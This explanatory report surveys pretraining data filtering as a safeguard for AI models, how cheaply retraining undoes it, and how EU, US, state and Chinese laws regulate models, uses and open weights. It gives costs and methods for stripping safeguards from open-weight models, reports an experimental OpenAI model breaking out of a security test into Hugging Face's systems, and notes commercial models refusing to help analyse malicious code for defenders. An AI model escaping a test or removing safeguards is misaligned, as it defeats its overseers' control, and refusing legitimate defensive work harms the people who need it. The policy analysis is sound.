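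Both kinds of removal had more effect on larger models. If that continues, the technique will work better on the models that matter most. Results from companies' own models are less impressive. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, reports that filtering reduced accuracy on questions about weapons of mass destruction by 33%, measured relative to random guessing. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's gpt-oss as a case where the technique was ineffective. They add that developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used to find it, which makes it hard to tell why some attempts work and others fail.

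### Proteins from viruses

Specialised biological models are a harder test for built-in safeguards, because developers usually publish their weights and the models are small enough for many people to retrain. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in missing letters, much as a chatbot learns to predict words, and biologists can use it to estimate what a mutation will do.

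The researchers, several of them from AISI, trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. From some they withheld all viral proteins and, in the strictest case, their close relatives too, which came to 4.8% of the entries. These models performed about as well as the ordinary ones on other proteins but worse on viral proteins, and the gap widened with size because the ordinary models improved faster. When predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the models trained without viral data gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as the ordinary models did, compared with 99% for other proteins.

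Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that the ordinary models handled best, and the researchers found almost no loss for some other families. They trained only one model of each kind, so the differences between sizes are less certain than they look. Their tests also measure skill with viral proteins in general, and nobody has worked out how such scores relate to the risk that someone will design a dangerous virus.

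Maiwald and colleagues then retrained the models on the withheld proteins, and models of every size regained almost all of the lost performance. At the prices the researchers assume, full recovery on the most demanding measure would cost about $1 in computing for the model with 150 million weights, about $15 for the one with 650 million, and $47 to $79 for the largest. The retrained models became slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was far smaller than their gain on viral ones.

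### More than ten times harder, for under $100

Maiwald and colleagues estimated that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100 in total. One full retraining run of the kind O'Brien and colleagues carried out takes about ten hours on a single advanced chip and costs roughly $50. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable collection of texts and can retrain a language model, which some would-be attackers cannot do.

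The low price is consistent with the finding of strong resistance, because each step costs only half a cent if 10,000 steps cost $50. At that rate, removing a safeguard that fails after 300 steps costs $1.50, and removing one that lasts more than thirty times as long still costs only about $50. The 10,000-step run was the longest that O'Brien and colleagues tried, so complete recovery might take more steps, but doubling the run would add only $50.

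Retraining is cheap because the attacker has little left to teach the model, which has already learned English, chemistry and ordinary biology from 550 billion tokens that someone else paid to process. The retraining run uses 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 as many. O'Brien and colleagues similarly observe that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at very little extra cost.

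*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), the newest work, raises the multiple again. Its method removes documents on a subject from the pretraining data, then periodically uses some of them during pretraining to push the model away from that subject. Medicine was again the stand-in. Restoring the ability of a model with about 1 billion weights to predict medical text took an attacker 20 times as much such text as it did after pretraining data filtering alone. For a model a ninth of that size, it took only three times as much. The increase with model size is promising, but the attack on the larger model still needed only about 2 million tokens, which would cost a few cents at the prices Maiwald and colleagues use.

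An attack on a larger model should also cost more money. The computation for a given run grows in proportion to the number of weights, so repeating the *Deep Ignorance* run on a model a hundred times larger would cost about $5,000. Studies disagree on whether larger models also need a longer run relative to their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found that they did, while Rathi and Radford found the opposite in language models. A $5,000 cost would deter a casual user but not the well-funded attacker that OpenAI imagined in its tests of gpt-oss, and only one person has to pay it if they then post the altered model.

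### Data and skill as the remaining barriers

If computing is this cheap, the safeguard's strength depends mostly on how hard it is to get and use the right texts. O'Brien and colleagues believe the texts may become the main obstacle. The collection they used for retraining and its test questions cost its creators more than $200,000, even though its material is fairly harmless. Assembling a dangerous collection would take more expertise, and an attacker with that expertise might need the model less.

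This is plausible but untested. Nobody has measured how good the texts must be, and Casper and colleagues call it unclear whether obtaining them is a real bottleneck. Obtaining data was plainly not a bottleneck for the protein models, since most of the relevant sequences are already public. Also, once someone assembles and publishes a collection, later attackers can use it without assembling their own.

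The skill needed to remove safeguards is falling too. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to partly reverse this kind of safeguard in a biological model over a weekend, for about $760. They urge governments to require DNA screening and to secure hazardous pathogen data. Agents can also rebuild some biological tools from published papers, so an attacker may not need the original weights.

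In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting biological data into five levels of protection, according to how much the data could help a model acquire dangerous abilities. The vast majority would fall in the lowest level, which has no restrictions. For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would send their programs to a secure computing centre and take away only checked results, as some health researchers already do with patient records.

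The protein study offers some support for this idea. When Maiwald and colleagues withheld only some viral families, the effect stayed largely within those families, and the models did not readily generalize to them from the rest. Controlling a narrow set of data could therefore limit a narrow set of abilities. But the proposal covers only newly created data, and it acknowledges that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, without the experimental measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect.

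### A duty that only the developer can carry out

In practice, only a foundation model's developer can filter its pretraining data, and it has to do so before release. A hospital, download site or software firm that later adapts or distributes the model cannot withhold texts the model was already trained on. These organizations could try unlearning, which has known weaknesses, but filtering the data would require them to repeat the pretraining, which few could afford. If lawmakers want this safeguard, they have to require it of the developer, because rules about applications or users cannot produce it.

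At least one developer of open-weight models accepts that this work has to come before release. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework ranks pretraining data filtering among the most durable defences but advises against relying on it alone.

A legal duty to plan and check the screening would work better if it applied before training began. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its screening failed, and might then have to start again. A regulator that first looks at the model shortly before release would have to choose between accepting the failure and demanding a very expensive repair.

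Requiring developers to filter their data would achieve little, because careless filtering would satisfy the rule. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned removing harmful material, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. A more useful rule would require developers to disclose these details and to measure, before release, how much money, data and skill it takes to restore the missing ability. The regulator could then treat a safeguard that costs $80 to undo differently from one that costs $80,000.

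### What honest researchers lose

Removing dangerous knowledge also removes useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, including many harmless documents. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the models became slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not at other subjects. Glarou and Jaggi also found more damage in biology than in general knowledge.

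The withheld material may be what virologists most need. University of Glasgow's *Protein Language Models could transform outbreak response* describes how researchers gave ESM-2 a single sequence from the virus that causes COVID-19 and a reference sequence for comparison. The model could identify where mutations were likely to accumulate in the protein that lets the virus enter human cells, partly because it had learned from related viruses. A version trained without viral proteins might do this less well early in a new outbreak, when scientists have very little data. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their proposed restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak.

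Virologists can retrain the model themselves, and some already do. *Fine-tuning protein language models unlocks the potential of underrepresented viral proteomes* (2025) presents this as ordinary science, because existing protein models are often weak on viruses. A law that banned restoring withheld knowledge would therefore apply to infectious disease researchers, unless it made exceptions based on who they were and what they were doing.

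Providers of hosted models can reduce the burden on research. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could make use of the weakness they found by training its model without the hazardous texts and connecting it to a database of them only when a trusted scientist is using the model.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject, such as virology, and direct most of what the model learns about that subject into its module. With the virology module removed, the model performs much like one that was never trained on the virology texts. The method worked in models with up to 5 billion weights, and one training run produced versions that would otherwise have taken five runs. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and host the complete model for vetted virologists.

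Attackers could still retrain the published version. Roland and colleagues tested it against an attacker with only about half a million tokens of text, and expect that someone with more could recover part of the ability. The developer would have to guard the missing module against theft. A laboratory that uses open weights to keep patient data on its own machines would have to work without the module.

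## Which part of the chain do current laws regulate?

Most of the AI laws in force in December 2026 mix the approaches. The European Union regulates both uses and models. California selects models by the amount of computing used to train them and places heavier duties on companies with high revenue. China mainly regulates services offered to the public. The United States has no federal statute on the most capable models, although several bills are before Congress.

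### How a European law on uses gained duties for models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI. The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set requirements for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. A large language model with no particular purpose didn't fit any of these categories. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament amended its version of the text to add duties for makers of foundation models.

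In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiation, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that the risks lay in applications and that the Act should regulate those, not the technology itself. They proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct and publish information about their models, at first without any penalties for breaches. France and Germany had domestic developers to consider, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively. During this dispute, Mensch compared foundation models to engines, and Bengio, Hinton and others signed their open letters.

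The negotiators reached a compromise that December. It placed binding duties on makers of general-purpose models, as Parliament wanted, but most were light, and the demanding ones covered only the most capable models. Codes of practice remained as a way for developers to show that they comply. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

### Above and below 10²⁵ operations

Since 2 August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, meaning individual additions or multiplications of numbers. Its developer must then also:

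- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, so the notice can be due before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as test results and the number of business users.

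Open-weight models get a partial exemption. If the licence is truly free, the developer need not prepare the documentation for regulators and downstream businesses, but must still meet the duties on copyright and training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer that publishes the weights of a very large model has the same duties as one that keeps them on its servers.

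The Commission enforces the rules on models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. National authorities enforce most of the rules on uses.

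The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so the Commission can already fine the developer of a foundation model, while an employer that sorts applicants with a tool built on that model has another year before the Act's main duties for high-risk uses apply.

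The Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. It does not expressly require a developer to test its model with the safeguards removed, but the AI Office could argue that a state-of-the-art evaluation includes such a test. Developers who sign the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 agree to consider whether their safeguards withstand retraining, and to give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. But signing is voluntary, and Meta, then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, refused to sign.

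### California's veto and what followed

California first tried a stronger form of model-level regulation. SB 1047, passed by the legislature in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (D. Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the bill's two main parts. Developers would have had to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have had a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sued them for damages if they didn't.

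The bill also required developers to assess what could go wrong if someone modified the model after training. This comes closer to requiring tests with the safeguards removed than anything in the laws that California and New York have passed since.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law based on size could give the public a false sense of security. His objection about deployment supports regulating uses, while his warning about smaller models supports regulating more models.

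A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and still applied regardless of how a model is used, but imposed lighter duties. The law, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure, and developers don't need state approval to release a model. A developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

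New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier text of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total on training such models. The final law replaces these spending thresholds with annual revenue of more than $500 million, which would exclude a well-funded laboratory that meets the spending thresholds but has nothing to sell.

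### Voluntary reviews in Washington

The federal government has so far relied more on requests than on legal requirements. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invited companies to give security agencies up to 30 days with their most capable models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A second order and an industry accord followed on 29 September. Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of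 regulating them.

The arrangement is less voluntary in practice than it looks. Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used export rules to make Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 for foreign nationals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. It also says that a proposed licensing system, which would require government approval for each advanced model, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Under such an informal system, companies face pressure to comply but have no settled standard to meet and no clear way to appeal.

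### What Congress is considering

None of the following is law, and any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses when the new Congress begins.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The text published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below:

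- **Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations** would publish a report on the model before or at release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large developers**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would publish and follow a risk plan, pay for an annual independent audit and register with the Commerce Department.
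- **Very large developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years, would hire a licensed outside body to keep assessing whether their safeguards are adequate.

"Adequate" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The outside body would also assess models that the company uses only internally.

Under the bill, publishing the weights of an existing model could count as a "substantial modification". If the change called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the developer would have to publish a new report. The bill also has its own version of the marginal risk test, which disregards information that people can get in similar form elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could not excuse its model's answers by showing that a rival's model gives the same ones.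 Another clause weakens this protection by counting help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that anything a downloadable model offers is public.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also describes an emergency power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Developers could challenge an order in court, and no other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds.

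LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Trahan, its leading Democratic sponsor, has since proposed a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have negotiated over a different plan. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could contest the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.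 Stan (2026) added in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the plan would cover the most capable models, that nobody had published a text, and that the main disagreement was over who would run the tests. The talks had stalled by 29 September, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

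Two newer proposals go further than either. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, even internal. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills, but point out that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. At the current pace of progress, the first models it covered would be several generations beyond today's.

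The distinction between models and uses also affects which level of government would regulate AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that a draft preceding the FRONTIER Act would have put a three-year block on state laws about developing AI, but not on those about using it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed the block to state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. This narrower block was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois statute. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the earlier draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. By December, neither the revised FRONTIER Act nor the other two bills would override stronger state laws.

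### China's rules for public services

China has no single AI statute. Its main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research and products the public cannot use. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

Technical guidance from 2024 explains how to carry out the assessment. The provider asks the model a set of forbidden questions, and the model must refuse to answer at least 95% of them. Under the guidance, firms that build on another company's model should choose one that the authorities have registered, so a rule about services also indirectly regulates the foundation model. But counting refusals reveals little about an open-weight model, because removing its safety fine-tuning takes few resources.

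### The laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | Status on 5 December 2026 | Trigger | Who bears the duty | Test with safeguards removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Law; main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Use in listed fields or regulated products | Makers and deployers of applications | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law; Commission can fine since August 2026 | Sale or release in the EU; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Model developer | Not expressly; voluntary code comes close |
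| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Model developer | Not by name; tests had to consider later modification |
| California SB 53 | Law | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Model developer | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 2027 | Frontier model and $500 million revenue | Model developer | No |
| US executive order, June 2026 | In effect, voluntary | Planned release of a highly capable model | Nobody; developers may take part | Framework unpublished as of September |
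| FRONTIER Act, July version | Proposed | 10²⁶ operations; more duties by revenue and spending | Model developer | None in the official summary |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation | Most advanced capabilities | Model developer | No text as of September |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Release of an advanced model | Model developer | Would depend on later rules |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Internal or external deployment | Model developer | Would depend on later standards |
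| China's 2023 measures | Law | Service offered to the public | Service provider | No; guidance counts refusals |

The last column shows a gap that matters most for open-weight models. OpenAI and Thinking Machines voluntarily tested hostile versions of their models. SB 53 would apparently allow a developer to publish a plan to test only the intact model, follow that plan, and release the weights.

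### What a computing threshold measures

Most of the model-level rules in the table depend on the number of operations used to train the model. For a typical language model, a developer can estimate this number before training starts by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. For every token it reads, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust that weight takes about four more operations.

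Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the product of those numbers by six gives an estimate of its training compute, about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well under half of California's, so the model would face the EU's stricter duties but none of SB 53's.

Computing power has advantages as a trigger for regulation. The developer knows the amount in advance, chip records and bills can confirm it, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would apply only after someone had found them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan add that it would reward developers for not looking for them.

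They also identify the main weakness, which is that the count is only a rough proxy. No research has found that danger begins at 10²⁶ operations. Supporters of SB 1047 picked the number to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Soon after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which did better on mathematics and programming because it used more computing to answer each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. AISI saw the same effect in its cyber tests. A count of training operations includes none of the computing a model uses after training.

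Training is also becoming more efficient. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halves every year, then in about three years and four months, 10²⁵ operations would be enough to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁶ today. The new model would fall below California's threshold. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider efficiency when they review its thresholds, but it only lets them raise the numbers, when greater efficiency is a reason to lower them. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold.

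OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model for which the company simulated a well-funded attacker, probably falls below even the EU's threshold. Its model card reports about 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia's H100 chips. At the chip's full rated speed in a common number format, roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and real training runs slower. Computing spent on producing synthetic training data could still push the total over the threshold. Specialised biological models, which can be far smaller, are further below it. President Biden's 2023 executive order tried to allow for this by setting a threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences that was a thousand times lower than its general one, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

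Even how to count training compute is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include synthetic data, failed training runs, or learning that continues after release. States could answer differently, and companies could exploit the differences to stay just below a threshold. The European Commission has settled some of these questions in guidelines that include synthetic data in the count. These difficulties are manageable if crossing the threshold only means that a developer must test and report, but they would be much more serious if a model below it counted as safe.

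### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on characteristics of the company. Their sample wording would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. Congress could choose another figure or count only spending on computing. They leave open what covered companies would have to do, which could range from publishing information to accepting inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants.

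The case for regulating the company rather than the model rests partly on dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival state steal a training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models that are more capable together than any one of them is alone. A rule about models could fail to cover all three. Regulating the company also avoids arguments over when an altered model counts as a new one, because the developer would report major new abilities at regular intervals, wherever they arose.

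Some writers compare AI developers to banks, which American law often regulates as institutions, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products regulators assess one at a time. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, but a drug does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does after selling it. The comparison to banks suits hosted models, which the provider can change or fail to protect at any time. It suits open-weight models less well, because the developer cannot control them after release.

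Companies might try to avoid the rules by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, because the law already has ways to treat related companies as one and there are too few frontier developers for one to do this unnoticed. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together to prevent it. However, the Act's upper tiers cover only companies with both high revenue and high spending, so a laboratory could spend billions on research, sell almost nothing and stay out of them.

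A small company may never spend $1 billion, so it is harder to cover even if it is only months behind the leaders, as AISI found recent open-weight models to be in hacking. People who modify models are even further from any such threshold. The EU's guidelines treat someone who modifies another developer's model as a developer only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. The retraining that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered model took about 1/1,800 of the original computing, so it would have had to be some 600 times larger to count. The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It adds the computing used for the original training to that used for any later fine-tuning, so on one reading a hobbyist who retrains a very large open-weight model becomes a frontier developer and must publish a report, which someone who intends to misuse the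 model is unlikely to do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, though they think the leading companies would still need rules of their own. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for the models behind the frontier. They consider strict limits on who may use or possess powerful models, but doubt that these would work without close international cooperation and worry about the harm to personal liberty. They most confidently support large public investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which is also where Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort.

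## What can model-level rules do about models that are already public or come from abroad?

A government can enforce its rules on a developer that has customers, staff or money in its territory. The EU AI Act, for example, applies to foreign companies that release a model in the EU, and the Commission can fine them. But a Chinese developer that publishes weights for anyone to download may have little in Europe or America for a regulator to seize. Even if it obeyed an order to withdraw the model, it could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

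Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who doubts that restricting American developers would stop capable models from spreading. The strength of this objection depends on how soon foreign open-weight models match the models that a law would restrict.

### How far open-weight models lag

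Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on 3 December 2026. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of general ability. The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

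These figures change from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. The releases Raschka lists show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. He points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best existing models may be greater.

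The lag is longer in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber tests. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test in July of Kimi K3, a model about three months behind the leaders in general ability. It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

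Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. AISI concludes that the gap of four to seven months it measured in July has broadly held, and treats this gap as advance notice. Defenders can expect that within several months a downloadable model will do without filters what hosted models do behind them today.

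### Who uses Chinese models

In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. The ranking probably overstates these models' share of the whole market because it leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples, according to The Record, include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. These examples show that a ban would affect ordinary companies, though not what share of American business depends on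 the models.

Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to keep publishing model weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the weights would let other companies serve the customers Moonshot could not.

### What open release is good for

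In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model, Hall reports. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told him that some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Outside researchers also needed the published weights of Meta's and Alibaba's models to measure how easily safety fine-tuning can be removed.

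Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples from other parts of the world. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model and released its weights, data and code.

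The benefits Mozilla lists are real, even though it campaigns for openness. None of the three projects needs a model that can break into a company's network. Toh and Jain would keep weights open for teaching and much research, and withhold only those of the most capable systems. That would protect most of the uses on Mozilla's list.

It would do less for competition and independence. A business that wants an alternative to a few American suppliers needs a model nearly as good as theirs. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model in September 2026 was three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price. If the law kept all models of that quality closed, customers would lose most of their bargaining power. Privacy would suffer too, because a hospital that keeps its records on its own machines would have to use a weaker model.

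### A government finding from 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, weighed these benefits against the risks in 2024. According to Toh and Jain's summary, it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and act if their abilities grew. The agency also wanted the government to keep the option of restricting exports later, according to an essay from CEPA, a Washington think tank.

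The evidence of danger is now much stronger, at least for hacking. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack on the Firefox browser with about $1,000 of computing.

The US government has more reason to act than it did in 2024, but restricting American developers would now achieve less. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 was among the most capable open-weight models in the world. By December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one. According to Mozilla, Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the summer of 2026.

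### Download sites

A download site has the most control over a model before making it public. The law could require the site to check new uploads, refuse copies stripped of safeguards, and respond quickly to takedown orders. These duties would apply equally to Chinese and American models. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) includes distributors, developers and governments among those whose mistakes could contribute to an AI-enabled terrorist attack.

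Such rules would mainly deter casual users and would not affect file-sharing networks or foreign download sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Checking uploads is also difficult because sites receive so many altered models, most of them made for harmless purposes.

### Cloud companies

The largest open-weight models need more hardware than most people own. Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, holding them in memory would take 14 advanced chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting those chips at about $5 an hour each would cost about $70 an hour, so most people who use such a model pay a company to run it for them.

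A company that hosts a model can filter and monitor its use, whoever developed it. A rule for hosts would therefore apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro on an American server even if Moonshot ignored American law. Hosts would have to add some protections, because open-weight models often come with few. In a comparison on bede.im, biologists used open-weight models through OpenRouter and found that even unaltered ones consistently answered their biology questions. The questions were legitimate, so a good host's filter should also let them through.

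Other cloud companies only rent out machines. They know who pays and how much computing the customer uses, but usually not what the customer runs. Checking customers' identities could help investigators after an attack and deter some attackers beforehand. Neither kind of control works against someone who owns the hardware or rents it in a country without such rules. Both are especially weak for specialised biological models, because many of these are small enough to run on one machine.

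### Government purchasing

The House chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models. Governments are large customers, so such a ban could change which models many firms use.

This would protect agencies from hidden flaws in a foreign model and from depending on a foreign supplier. It would do almost nothing about misuse, because attackers can use the model without a federal contract. Building up American open-weight models could make misuse slightly easier, since users can strip the safeguards from an American model with as little effort as from a Chinese one.

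### Export controls

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The Commerce Department's June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worked because Anthropic held the weights and could switch the models off. Nobody could have done that with an open-weight model. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered some closed weights but not published ones.

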